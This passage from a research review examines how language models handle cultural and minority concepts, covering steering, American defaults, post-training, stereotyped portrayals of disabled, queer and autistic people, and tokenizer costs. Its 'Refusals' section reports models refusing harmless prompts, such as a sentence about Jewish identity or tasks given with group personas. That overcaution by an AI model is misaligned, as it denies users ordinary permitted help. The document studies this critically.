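| Names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

Stating the country worked better than steering on every kind of question. Both helped far more with cities than with customs, but the city questions were the easiest, since choosing Istanbul over Chicago for a user in Turkey takes only basic geography. The CulturalBench questions are closer to what the dispute is about, and on those, stating the country added only 11 points and left about one answer in seven wrong.

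The vectors generalized to some extent across topics and countries. One calculated only from questions about names also helped with questions about cities. An average of the vectors for other countries raised the share of local answers for Turkey from 56% to 68%, although it included nothing from the Turkish prompts. The average vector also helped when the researchers offered five options from five countries. This suggests that it did more than push the model away from the American answer, which could have explained the gain when there were only two options.

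In longer writing, naming the country in the prompt made the models' responses more alike and more stereotyped. The researchers tested this with 24 writing tasks, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each. The increase in similarity was clear for Gemma but very small for GPT-4o. Steered responses from the smaller Gemma were more varied than its responses to prompts that named the country. They also seemed less stereotyped in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish.

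But GPT-4o made those last judgments. Veselovsky and colleagues accept that people from these cultures should be asked, and their own examples show why. With the vector for Turkey, the model answered a request for a traditional dance with the dabke, which it described as a dance of Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, and a request for a local recipe with a Syrian dip. With the vector for Bangladesh, it gave a classical dance from Tamil Nadu, in the far south of India. These are single examples, but they suggest that steering can produce answers from the wrong country in roughly the right part of the world.

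Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) later had more success in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They built vectors for 22 countries from patterns in the activations that distinguished one country from another. Two AI judges compared the steered responses of the same Gemma model with responses to prompts that named the country. The judges found the steered responses more faithful in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. They also preferred the steered responses for including less common cultural material, by 53% to 17%. This counts against the worry that models fail to retain whatever is rare in their training text.

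The results varied by country. Steering won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand but only 5 of 25 for Egypt, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also kept only countries with at least 500 statements in their source dataset, which excluded all of sub-Saharan Africa. The test therefore left out the communities whose concepts a model is most likely to lack.

### Defaults in newer models

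Veselovsky and colleagues treat the default as more clearly American than their data show. When the smaller Gemma was asked questions in English with no country stated, it chose the American answer about 60% of the time from two options and 22% from five, little better than guessing.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The study asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in 12 languages, without naming a country or offering options. In languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer, although it was correct for the relevant countries only 26% of the time. The gap between these figures ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

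In most of these responses, the model gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one. This happened in 17.5% of all responses. In another 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. These results fit the view that models have the local knowledge. But some errors remained when the researchers did name the country. Among the stronger models, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' remaining mistakes.

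Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use what they can infer about a user. The models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, both from 2026. In each conversation, the user gave hints about where they lived, such as mentioning a French shop, and then asked a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. The best models could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they were much worse at answering in that country's units. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger ones nearly closed the gap.

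This is probably the clearest case of unused knowledge, because the same models could identify the country and, with a better prompt, give the right unit. But smaller models still had trouble with the better prompt, and units of measurement are among the simplest cultural facts.

Models have more difficulty with values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' answers to survey questions and typical answers in several countries. When GPT-5 was told to answer for India, its distance from Indian answers fell from 187 to 128. When it was told to answer for Japan, its distance from American answers rose from 87 to 318, but its distance from Japanese answers barely changed, from 255 to 253. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 reduced its distance from Japanese answers from 252 to 98, so a model can learn to approximate them from text. GPT-5 could evidently move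 away from American answers without knowing, or without using, the typical Japanese ones.

Clearer questions can also expose gaps in what models know. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested models on Korean users' vague questions about images. After the researchers made the questions explicit, the share of errors caused by missing knowledge of Korea rose from 12.7% to 19.0%. For example, models mistook orange bags beside a rural road for wasp traps or safety markers, but Korean drivers would know they held sand for snowy weather. The share may have risen only because other errors became rarer, but some of these failures remained even when the questions were explicit.

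### What post-training changes

If models learn about many communities in pretraining, post-training may keep them from using that knowledge. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) argues that developers now fill post-training with reasoning, coding and mathematics, which leaves little room for material about particular cultures.

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that American answers became more common in every model family, apparently because post-trained models list more possible answers and the United States is often one of them. The same change reduced the imbalance among countries that share a language. So in this test, post-training mostly added American material without removing local material. Post-training can also shift different models in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that it made Llama more willing to put a user's preferences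 ahead of cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral follow the norms more.

In a controlled experiment for *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of three models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. The models soon chose the favored side by default, as intended. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when a prompt described that side and explicitly asked for it.

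The researchers then checked whether the models were declining to give the other side's answer or could no longer recognize it. In most cases they could no longer recognize it, so by this test they had lost the concept. But a little further training on recognition alone raised Llama 3.1's ability both to recognize and to give the answer from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed mostly the same. Such fast recovery suggests that the model still had the knowledge, but in a form that ordinary prompts couldn't reach, which for users, who can only write prompts, is much the same as not having it.

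Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, whereas developers train models with many aims at once. The experiment shows that post-training can do this kind of damage, but it does not measure how much post-training has done to the models people use.

### Refusals

A model may also refuse questions it could answer. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, GPT-4o refused 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt did not state a country. They suggest that the refusals reflect safeguards against cultural bias. The refusals are weak evidence that safety rules suppress minority content, because such prompts give little basis for inferring where the user lives, and refusing may be the best response.

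Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, looked at what refusals hold back. They put survey questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Models that had completed post-training refused 24% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as homosexuality and domestic violence, against 12% of harmless ones. When a model refused, the researchers examined the probabilities it had assigned to each permitted answer at that moment. They scored the resulting average like this:

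score = 1 − |model's answer − average human answer| ÷ length of the answer scale

On sensitive questions, these unspoken answers scored 0.718, while the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. In one model, OLMo-32B, the refusal rate rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three stages of post-training, but the answers it did give became no less accurate. The researchers could also raise or lower refusals by changing the model's activations. When they lowered refusals, the model gave the answer that its probabilities had favored.

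This is good evidence of suppression, though the difference in scores is small, at less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and it compares questions that models refused with questions they answered. Suppression explained only some of the failures. Models often refused questions about LGBTQ+ people but were fairly accurate when they answered. They answered questions about gender equality readily but inaccurately, which suggests that what they had learned was wrong. Refusals are not inevitable, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones and was the most accurate model on the sensitive ones.

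The score also measures closeness to average national opinion. A gay Egyptian gains little from a model that stops refusing and reports what most Egyptians think of gay people. Other refusals silence minorities directly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", apparently because it mentioned a religion. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models refused harmless tasks more often when the prompt told them to answer as a member of a particular group. When told to answer as a Black person, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

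### Minorities within a country or a language

Most of this research treats a country as a culture and uses language as a clue to the country. Language is a real clue. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that models answered questions about China and Indonesia better in Chinese and Indonesian than in English. But language is only a rough clue. French is spoken in both France and Haiti, and Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models favored answers for France and neglected those for Haiti.

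Steering a model toward a country may even make that country's minorities less visible. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries and asked how each would answer. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B's answers varied 1.22 times as much as the respondents' real answers. After the first stage of post-training, they varied only 0.59 times as much. Not all of the earlier variety reflected knowledge of the respondents, because the model was right slightly less often than someone who always gave the most common answer. But when Ziaei trained a later version on survey data to make it more accurate, its answers for Nigerians kept only 11% of the real variation, compared with at least 70% for the Western countries. Such a model makes nearly all Nigerians sound alike, whatever their religion, region or politics.

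*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) similarly found that models could describe the gender patterns of India, Kenya and Nigeria, but favored men when they wrote media content in local languages.

For groups of English speakers, the best test of the view uses reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the people they target have adopted as terms of pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built to moderate online content. The test used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, that members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. No system agreed reliably with the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. The comparison puts the systems at some disadvantage, because the labellers assumed that the writer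 belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. If the models had the concept and only needed a reminder, their decisions should have improved. The definitions changed the reasons the models gave more than the decisions themselves. The models could repeat an explanation of reclaiming a slur but still couldn't reliably recognize examples of it.

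## The view that models hold an outsider's version of the concepts

It is hard to call the concept of a reclaimed slur either missing or unused in the systems that Chance and Chang tested. A third view is that models have an outsider's version of many such concepts. Models have learned from a great deal of text about marginalized groups, much of it written by outsiders. These writers often dwell on what strikes them as strange, sad or inspiring, and a model that learns from them may do the same.

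### When one concept crowds out another

This view draws on a philosophical argument about people. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, objects to the common assumption that hermeneutical injustice always involves a gap in the shared stock of concepts. Her main example is Chanel Miller, whom Brock Turner, a Stanford student and competitive swimmer, sexually assaulted while she was unconscious. Miller understood that she was a victim of rape, and everyone else involved knew the word too. But Turner's father wrote to the judge about his son's dedication to sport and study, and a childhood friend wrote that Turner was not a monster. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, and he served three.

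Falbo thinks a second concept, "golden boy", kept people from seeing the man as a rapist. The philosopher Kate Manne sets out the reasoning: golden boys are not rapists, this man is a golden boy, and therefore he is not a rapist. People who reason this way have the concept of a rapist. Falbo compares them to someone who knows what fruit is but doesn't count an avocado as one because they associate fruit with sweetness. She calls the injustice to Miller *positive* because a distorting concept is present, and the injustice to Carmita Wood *negative* because a concept is missing.

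Some of Turner's supporters seem to have accepted much of what happened while refusing to use the word for it. The friend wrote that rape on campus "isn't always because people are rapists", and Miller recalls that even after the conviction people spoke only of a "horrible mess". Manne discusses the case as a testimonial injustice, like the one Marge Sherwood suffered, but disbelief alone doesn't explain why they refused the word. Falbo's correction to Fricker is partly a matter of emphasis, though, because Fricker had already discussed Edmund White's novel about a gay youth in the 1950s who had to struggle against the idea that homosexuality was a sickness.

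A distorting concept can also be flattering. Falbo borrows the term "controlling images" from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who used it for stereotypes of Black women. One is the "mammy", a faithful servant who cares for her white employers' family better than for her own. People can use this image to praise women who fit it and to justify blaming women who want different work.

If Falbo is right, a model could pass a recognition test for a concept and still fail the people who need it. For example, it might define disability pride correctly but still portray a disabled person as a tragic figure or a hero. Adding the right concept to the training data would not be enough, because the misleading one would still be there, probably in far more documents.

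### Text about a group and text by its members

One reason to expect models to learn an outsider's version is that people rarely mention their identity when they write about something else. A blind programmer who posts about a software bug has no reason to bring up blindness, so a model cannot connect the post with blind people. A newspaper profile of the same programmer will probably mention blindness in the first sentence. The phrase "a blind person" therefore gets its associations from text in which blindness is the topic, such as medical advice, charity appeals and human-interest stories. Blind people write some of this text themselves, but what they write about the rest of their lives rarely identifies them as blind.

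The most direct test of this view compares models' answers with those of outsiders. If a model has only an outsider's understanding of a group, its impersonation of that group should resemble a non-member's. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) had four models answer as members of 16 demographic groups, and compared the results with answers from about 3,200 people, both members and non-members.

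Wang and colleagues conclude that models misportray groups and flatten them, making their members sound too much alike. Ziaei's simulated Nigerians are an extreme case of flattening. Wang and colleagues also warn that naming an identity in a prompt can essentialize it, which means treating it as though it determined everything a person thinks. They attribute misportrayal and flattening to how developers train models, so they expect both to persist in newer models trained the same way.

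The question matters in practice because some researchers now use models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues treat this substitution as a possible epistemic injustice as well as a threat to accuracy. If models systematically misrepresent a group, studies that rely on those models misrepresent what the group's members know.

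### Disability with the hardship removed

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral) to imagine being a disabled person and write a social media post introducing themselves. The prompts specified autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or just "a disability". Each prompt also asked for further details, such as the day's activities or the writer's emotions. Each model wrote ten posts for every combination of six kinds of person and six requests, for a total of 360. The researchers compared these with 1,250 posts on six Reddit forums by people who described themselves as disabled.

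A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but rated 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. A second program found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the Reddit posts, 4% of Gemini's posts, a single Mixtral post and none of GPT-4o mini's. Yet a sixth of the prompts had asked for a person with depression.

The vocabulary differed just as much, with words such as "community", "journey" and "grateful" distinguishing the generated posts and "job", "pain", "school" and "doctor" the Reddit posts. The models also tended to tell the same story, in which a challenge leads to personal growth and then to acceptance. Bombieri and colleagues connect this with what critics call "inspiration porn", stories that use disabled people to inspire everyone else. Like Collins's "mammy", the image is complimentary but leaves little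 room for people who don't fit it.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. People often go to a forum when something has gone wrong, and about a sixth of the Reddit posts came from a forum for depression. The models were writing introductions, which people usually try to make pleasant. The programs also judged tone largely from individual words, and no disabled people assessed the generated posts.

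A second comparison avoids most of these problems. Bombieri and colleagues had the same models write another 360 posts each as just "a person". Those were almost all positive too, so the cheerfulness isn't specific to disability. But these posts described careers, adventures, dinners and sunsets, and they recounted ordinary days without drawing lessons from them. The posts written as disabled people talked more about inclusion, strength and victory. They also mentioned work less, yet "job" distinguished the real disabled writers from the invented ones more than any other word the researchers analyzed, so the models had left out one of the real writers' main concerns.

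Models also associate disability with hardship. Bombieri and Rospocher had earlier asked several models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, to fill in questionnaires as disabled people. The imagined respondents had less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Models therefore produced a gloomy stereotype when filling in questionnaires and an uplifting one when asked to write a post. Disabled people have long complained about both stereotypes in the work of non-disabled writers, so the results fit the idea that models have picked up an outsider's view of disability.

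The prompts were deliberately open-ended, so the responses show what models write by default. A model might write a convincing post about losing disability benefits if someone asked for one. In that case, some of the distortion would come from the model not using what it knows, and a more specific request could correct it. But many users who ask for a disabled character will not know what to specify.

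Zhang (2025), in *Unheard and Misunderstood*, found a similar pattern in stories about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Zhang had GPT-4o write in the voices of six invented people with ADHD about relationships, daily life, work and diagnosis, and compared the results with Reddit posts. One Reddit writer was angry about having to ask a health provider for an evaluation for ten years before getting one, whereas GPT-4o's 52-year-old character called a late diagnosis "bittersweet" and looked forward to the future. Reddit writers sometimes attributed trouble at work to colleagues who disliked them and made false complaints, while GPT-4o's stories attributed it to the narrator's wandering attention.

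This is a bachelor's thesis in which one student judged one model's output, so it is weak evidence. But Zhang looked for six ways a story might misrepresent an experience and found all of them except a lack of words for it. Zhang suggests that models omit any experience that nobody has named, but the study couldn't test this because the condition Zhang chose already has a name and a large literature. The results do suggest that a model can have all the vocabulary and still change what a story is about, in this case from how other people behave to what is wrong with the narrator.

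### Queer people who talk about being queer

Newer models show similar narrowing. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) gave four open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, short scenes about everyday matters, such as a friend asking about holiday plans. When Gemma played a "cis man" (a man who is not transgender) in that scene, the character talked about a small gathering with his aging parents. When it played a gay man, the character recalled an aunt asking at Christmas whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

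Neither answer is objectionable on its own, so Ghosal and colleagues looked at the overall pattern. They used 20 phrases for queer people, such as "trans woman" and "gay person". For comparison, they used three phrases that mentioned no sexuality or gender history, such as "woman", and nine that ruled out being queer in some way, such as "straight woman". The scenes involved housing, medical care, work, friendship and letters of recommendation. Each model wrote 18,600 responses for each setting.

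The researchers sorted the responses into topics with a computer program and measured how differently each model distributed its topics between two groups of people. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then:

topic divergence = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero if the model raises every topic equally often for both groups. In every setting and for every model, the topics for queer people differed from those for both comparison groups by more than chance would explain. The models had queer people talk more about pronouns, discrimination and family conflict. In the medical scenes, queer patients talked more about sexual health and gender transition, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. Transgender patients face this problem in real clinics, where a doctor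 may ask about their gender when they have come about something unrelated. They call it "trans broken arm syndrome".

Human readers noticed the difference as well. Ghosal and colleagues took 204 responses from each of two models, removed the identity terms, and asked LGBTQ+ raters whether each one portrayed a queer person. Some responses contained no clue, so the researchers assumed that raters could only guess at those:

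chance of answering "queer" = ½p + (1 − p)θ

Here p is the share of responses without a clue, and θ is how often raters answer "queer" when a response has one. For responses to prompts about queer people, the researchers estimated that 38% of Gemma's and 74% of Llama's contained a clue, and that raters almost always recognized it. These estimates depend somewhat on the choice to count the midpoint of the rating scale as "queer". When the researchers didn't count it that way, one of their three statistical conclusions changed.

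It is less clear how much the stories should differ. Ghosal and colleagues accept that queer people face more discrimination, so realistic stories would mention it more often. They did not compare the models' stories with stories by queer people, which may well mention awkward relatives at Christmas. The study shows that models give queer characters a different set of concerns, but it doesn't show that these are the concerns an outsider would imagine. The medical scenes are the best evidence of distortion, because there the models repeat a mistake patients have complained about.

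In letters of recommendation, however, the models covered much the same topics for queer and other students, perhaps because such letters follow a strict form. A model whose instructions mention someone's identity can therefore still write about their work, and the narrowing of topics depends on the kind of text.

### Autism as other people's responsibility

Many descriptions of autism take an outsider's view, attributing difficult conversations between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. An autistic researcher proposed instead that the two sides misread each other, and called this the *double empathy problem*. Later studies support this proposal, finding that non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic people's facial expressions and intentions, and that some prefer to avoid autistic people.

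*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these views GPT-4o mini's answers would reflect. The model controlled four simulated college students who had an afternoon to complete a group assignment. The researchers made each student autistic in turn, changing little else, and ran each version 30 times. After every conversation, they had the model answer questions from each student's point of view.

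Non-autistic students reported difficulties after 58% of their conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic one. They said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism 77% of the time, usually by being more patient and supportive. The autistic students hardly noticed, rating how differently others had treated them at 2.2 out of 10 and how well others had treated them at 9.2. They also reported difficulties caused by their partner's not being autistic 76% of the time, while non-autistic students reported difficulties caused by autism only 35% of the time.

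In the explanations, the autistic students struggled with hints and noise, while the other students had to check on them, include them and simplify ideas for them. The autistic students were grateful for the help and sometimes wanted more. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents autistic people as socially dependent on others.

The numbers alone don't establish that. Real autistic people might also report more difficulty than their coworkers do, and Park and colleagues did not ask any. Some questions also included an instruction to consider autism as a cause, which makes answers about autism more likely. The written explanations are more convincing. They almost always made the non-autistic student responsible for a successful conversation and presented being treated as an equal as something to be thankful for.

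This looks like the kind of case Falbo describes, where an older and more common concept blocks a better one. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask the model to explain the double empathy problem. If it could, they would know it had the better concept but had still relied on the deficit view. Park and colleagues suggest building the idea into the design of future models, but Falbo's argument gives a reason to doubt that teaching models the idea would be enough.

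### What only experience can teach

All this evidence is compatible with the fairly optimistic conclusion that models would improve if they learned from more text by the people concerned. A stronger claim is that no text, whoever wrote it, could give a model these concepts, because text cannot convey lived experience.

Fürst's *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice* (2023) does not discuss models, but its account of Wood's case shows what the claim would involve. The account relies on *phenomenal concepts*, which represent experiences in terms of what it is like to have them. Philosophers disagree about how these concepts work, but most agree that people acquire them only by having an experience and paying attention to it. If so, Wood already had a phenomenal concept of what was happening to her. She lacked a *public concept*, which people can learn without having had the experience.

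Fürst describes two steps from one to the other. In the first, Wood could not put the feeling into words, but she could compare it with feelings that had names, such as unease, intimidation and threat, and describe what had caused it. Other women recognized it, and they could then think of it as the experience that women like them typically have when men at work behave this way. In the second step, the activists tried out existing terms. "Exploitation", for example, could draw attention to the men's power over the women, but none of the terms covered everything, and eventually someone suggested "harassment".

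The feeling guided the search throughout. If the women had described only the behavior, such as a man trying to kiss a colleague, a listener could have taken it for flirting. Their sense of threat showed that it was something else, and that it was wrong. Fürst adds that a public concept always leaves out part of what the experience is like, and that full understanding plausibly requires both kinds of concept.

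Men who have never experienced sexual harassment can learn what it is from women's testimony, apply the term correctly and take complaints seriously. Most people rely on testimony in a similar way to understand experiences they have not had. Someone who thinks models have no experiences could still conclude that they lack all phenomenal concepts and so can never fully understand harassment, disability or racism. One reply is that if learning from testimony is good enough for people, it is unfair to demand more of a model.

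Fürst complicates this reply by distinguishing three grades of knowledge of what an experience is like, following the philosopher Yuri Cath. People with gold-standard knowledge have had the experience. Those with silver-standard knowledge have had similar ones, and may use imagination to get closer. Bronze-standard knowledge is purely descriptive. A man who remembers feeling trapped and threatened can reach silver, but a model without experiences can only have bronze, so it would differ from a sympathetic outsider.

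Even so, a model without experiences would also have only bronze-standard knowledge of toothache, swimming and the pleasures of wealth, so the difference wouldn't be specific to marginalized groups.

The argument needs another step to explain why models would serve some people worse than others. Because marginalized groups have had less influence on shared vocabulary, the public concepts for their experiences are often cruder. A person can make up for a crude concept by drawing on experience, but a model that has only public concepts cannot. Its lack of experience would therefore limit it more with these groups than with people whose lives novelists and journalists have described in detail. But this disparity depends on what has been written, so a model's bronze-standard knowledge should improve as communities develop and publish better public concepts.

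Pohlhaus would reject the starting point, since she holds that something only one person could follow isn't a concept. On her view, a model that has learned everything people can communicate about an experience has the relevant concepts, though it may lack a feeling.

The posts that Bombieri and colleagues reproduce suggest that models do learn from descriptions of experience. Mixtral's imagined depressed person finds it hard to get out of bed and is sometimes overcome by sadness without warning. A real writer on the depression forum can barely get out of bed either. Gemini's autistic character finds certain textures unbearable and needs quiet after seeing people. Someone trying to explain the experience would mention these details. The generated posts differ from the real ones mainly in what comes next. Gemini's character goes on to express pride and hopes to educate others, whereas the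 writer on the autism forum is close to a meltdown and wants to be left alone. A few excerpts can't prove the point, but in these cases the models seem to have learned how people describe the feeling and then wrongly inferred how they respond to it.

### Where the distortion comes from

Developers could correct a distortion more easily if they knew which stage of training caused it. Pretraining probably accounts for some of it. Bombieri and colleagues review studies of BERT and GPT-2, older models without modern post-training. Those models treated sentences mentioning disability as more negative, and BERT tended to present disability as a medical problem. Models therefore seem to have learned a view of disability from text alone that was closer to pity than to inspiration.

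The inspiring tone appeared later. One study in the same review found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than earlier models did. Bombieri and colleagues think post-training is the likely cause, because human raters may mark down answers that sound bitter or despairing. Zhang gives the same explanation for GPT-4o's happy endings. It would also explain why the posts by people without disabilities were cheerful. The flattening may have a similar cause. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found that post-training to align models with human preferences made their concepts less varied.

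The explanation is plausible, but neither Bombieri and colleagues nor Zhang tested it. GPT-4 differs from GPT-2 in size and training data as well as post-training. Ghosal and colleagues used only post-trained models, so their results can't show what the same models would have written before post-training.

Some of the distortion may also come from the instruction to impersonate someone. People normally mention a fact because it is relevant, so a novelist asked by a stranger for a post by "a person with blindness" would probably write about blindness. Ghosal and colleagues' comparison groups show this effect in a few settings. In Gemma's housing scenes, for example, calling someone "straight" or "cis" changed the topics about as much as calling them queer did, relative to an unlabelled person. In most settings, though, the models treated queer people differently from people with these other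 labels, so the presence of a label doesn't fully explain the distortion.

The distortion also appears when models are not impersonating the group. In about half of Ghosal and colleagues' scenes, the user was the queer person and the model played a landlord, doctor or friend. In some responses, the model's character assured the user that it would respect their pronouns, though the user had only asked about something like a lease. Park and colleagues describe an earlier study in which ChatGPT assessed two résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. It often praised that candidate too warmly while playing down their experience. That task involved no role-play, but the assessments showed the same mix of flattery and low expectations as the simulated group assignment.

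Researchers could separate these causes by giving the prompts that Bombieri and colleagues used to copies of an open model saved before and after each stage of post-training. They could also give the prompts to disabled and non-disabled people, as Wang and colleagues did with their own questions. If the earliest copy's answers resembled those of the disabled participants and later copies produced more cheerful text, developers could fix much of the problem by changing what they reward in post-training. If the earliest copy's answers resembled those of the non-disabled participants, developers would need different training text.

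## Whether splitting words into fragments damages concepts

Before either stage of training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It usually keeps common English words whole but breaks rarer words, and words in many other languages, into fragments. Some critics suspect that a model can't properly learn a concept if it only sees the concept's name in pieces. If they are right, some communities are at a disadvantage before training begins, however much they have written.

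### How a tokenizer gets its tokens

Most developers build their tokenizers with *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which engineers adapted from a method for compressing files. BPE starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, 2025).

Suppose the whole training text consists of "her" ten times, "him" five times, "he" and "his" four times each, "air" twice and "xir" once. "Xir" is a form of "xe", one of the *neopronouns* that some non-binary people use instead of "he" or "she". At first every letter is a separate token. The pair "h" and "e" occurs 14 times, more than any other pair, so the program joins it into a new token, "he", throughout the text. Then it counts the pairs again and joins the most common one.

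| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 14 | he |
| 2 | he + r | 10 | her |
| 3 | h + i | 9 | hi |
| 4 | hi + m | 5 | him |
| 5 | hi + s | 4 | his |
| 6 | i + r | 3 | ir |
| 7 | a + ir | 2 | air |

The developer decides in advance how many tokens to allow. If the limit is seven new tokens, the program stops before it joins "x" to "ir", a pair that occurs only once. It then applies the same joins, in the same order, to any new text, so "her" becomes one token and "xir" becomes two, "x" and "ir". The tokenizer of Pythia, a real family of models, splits "xir" the same way.

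Recent tokenizers often have between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens, and most start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte but a Hindi letter takes three, so the program needs two joins to assemble one Hindi letter. Because the program counts pairs across the whole collection, a language that makes up little of the collection gets few joins.

### What a premium of four costs

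Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a poor way to compare costs between languages, because a single word of Zulu can express what takes several words in English. Researchers therefore also measure the *token premium*:

premium = tokens for a text in the language ÷ tokens for the same text in English

Companies usually charge for their models by the token. If a charity pays $1 to have a model read a batch of letters in English, the same letters in a language with a premium of 4 will cost $4. The premium also reduces how much text fits in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens will hold only as much text in that language as 32,000 tokens would hold in English, so a chatbot will lose the beginning of a long conversation much sooner.

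The amount of computing can grow faster than the price. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the training cost, because models compare every token with every other. By that reasoning, a premium of 4 would multiply the cost by 16. But *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) points out that these comparisons are only part of a model's work, so the real increase should be smaller.

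Serval also shows that a modest token premium can lead to a much larger difference in cost when a program resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. Google doubles its price for Gemini 3.1 Pro once the input passes 200,000 tokens. In a simulation where French took 1.41 times as many tokens as English, a French conversation passed that threshold at turn 29 and the same conversation in English at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

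### How large the premiums are now

The first systematic measurements, reported by Petrov and colleagues in 2023, found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, report that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many with the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025), in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer still used an average of 357 tokens for a sentence in the Myanmar script, compared with 50 for one in the Latin alphabet.

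OpenAI introduced a better tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024 and kept it for the GPT-5 models. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), the change cut the premium for Hindi from 4.78 to 1.57 and for Marathi from 5.04 to 1.82. Some languages with less text gained less. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted tokens in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that the newer tokenizer still had premiums of 6.8 for Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, and 3.1 for Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria.

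In September 2026, Serval compared seven widely used tokenizers on professional translations of English news. The premium for the median language ranged from 1.69 to 2.15 across tokenizers. For some languages, it varied far more.

| Language | Lowest premium | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) |
| Spanish | 1.23 (Gemma 3) | 1.46 (Llama 3) |
| French | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
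| Arabic | 1.30 (Mistral) | 1.73 (Llama 3) |
| Wolof | 1.62 (OpenAI) | 1.79 (Qwen3) |
| Tahitian | 2.08 (OpenAI) | 2.36 (DeepSeek) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) |

The 15-fold differences of 2023 have not quite disappeared, but they now depend on which company's model someone uses. On Google's Gemma 3, the same text even takes fewer tokens in Hindi than in French.

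The Latin alphabet doesn't guarantee a low premium either. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 pieces of beginners' programming advice into five languages. On the GPT-4o tokenizer, Yoruba had a premium of 2.37, while Bengali, which has its own script, had a premium of only 1.56. Roy and colleagues suspect the cause is Yoruba's tone marks and underdots, which tokenizers may cover badly. On the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, the premium for Bengali was about 4.5. A school with a poor internet connection might well choose an open model because it can run on the school's own computers, but a context window of the same size would then hold only about a third as much Bengali as with the GPT-4o tokenizer.

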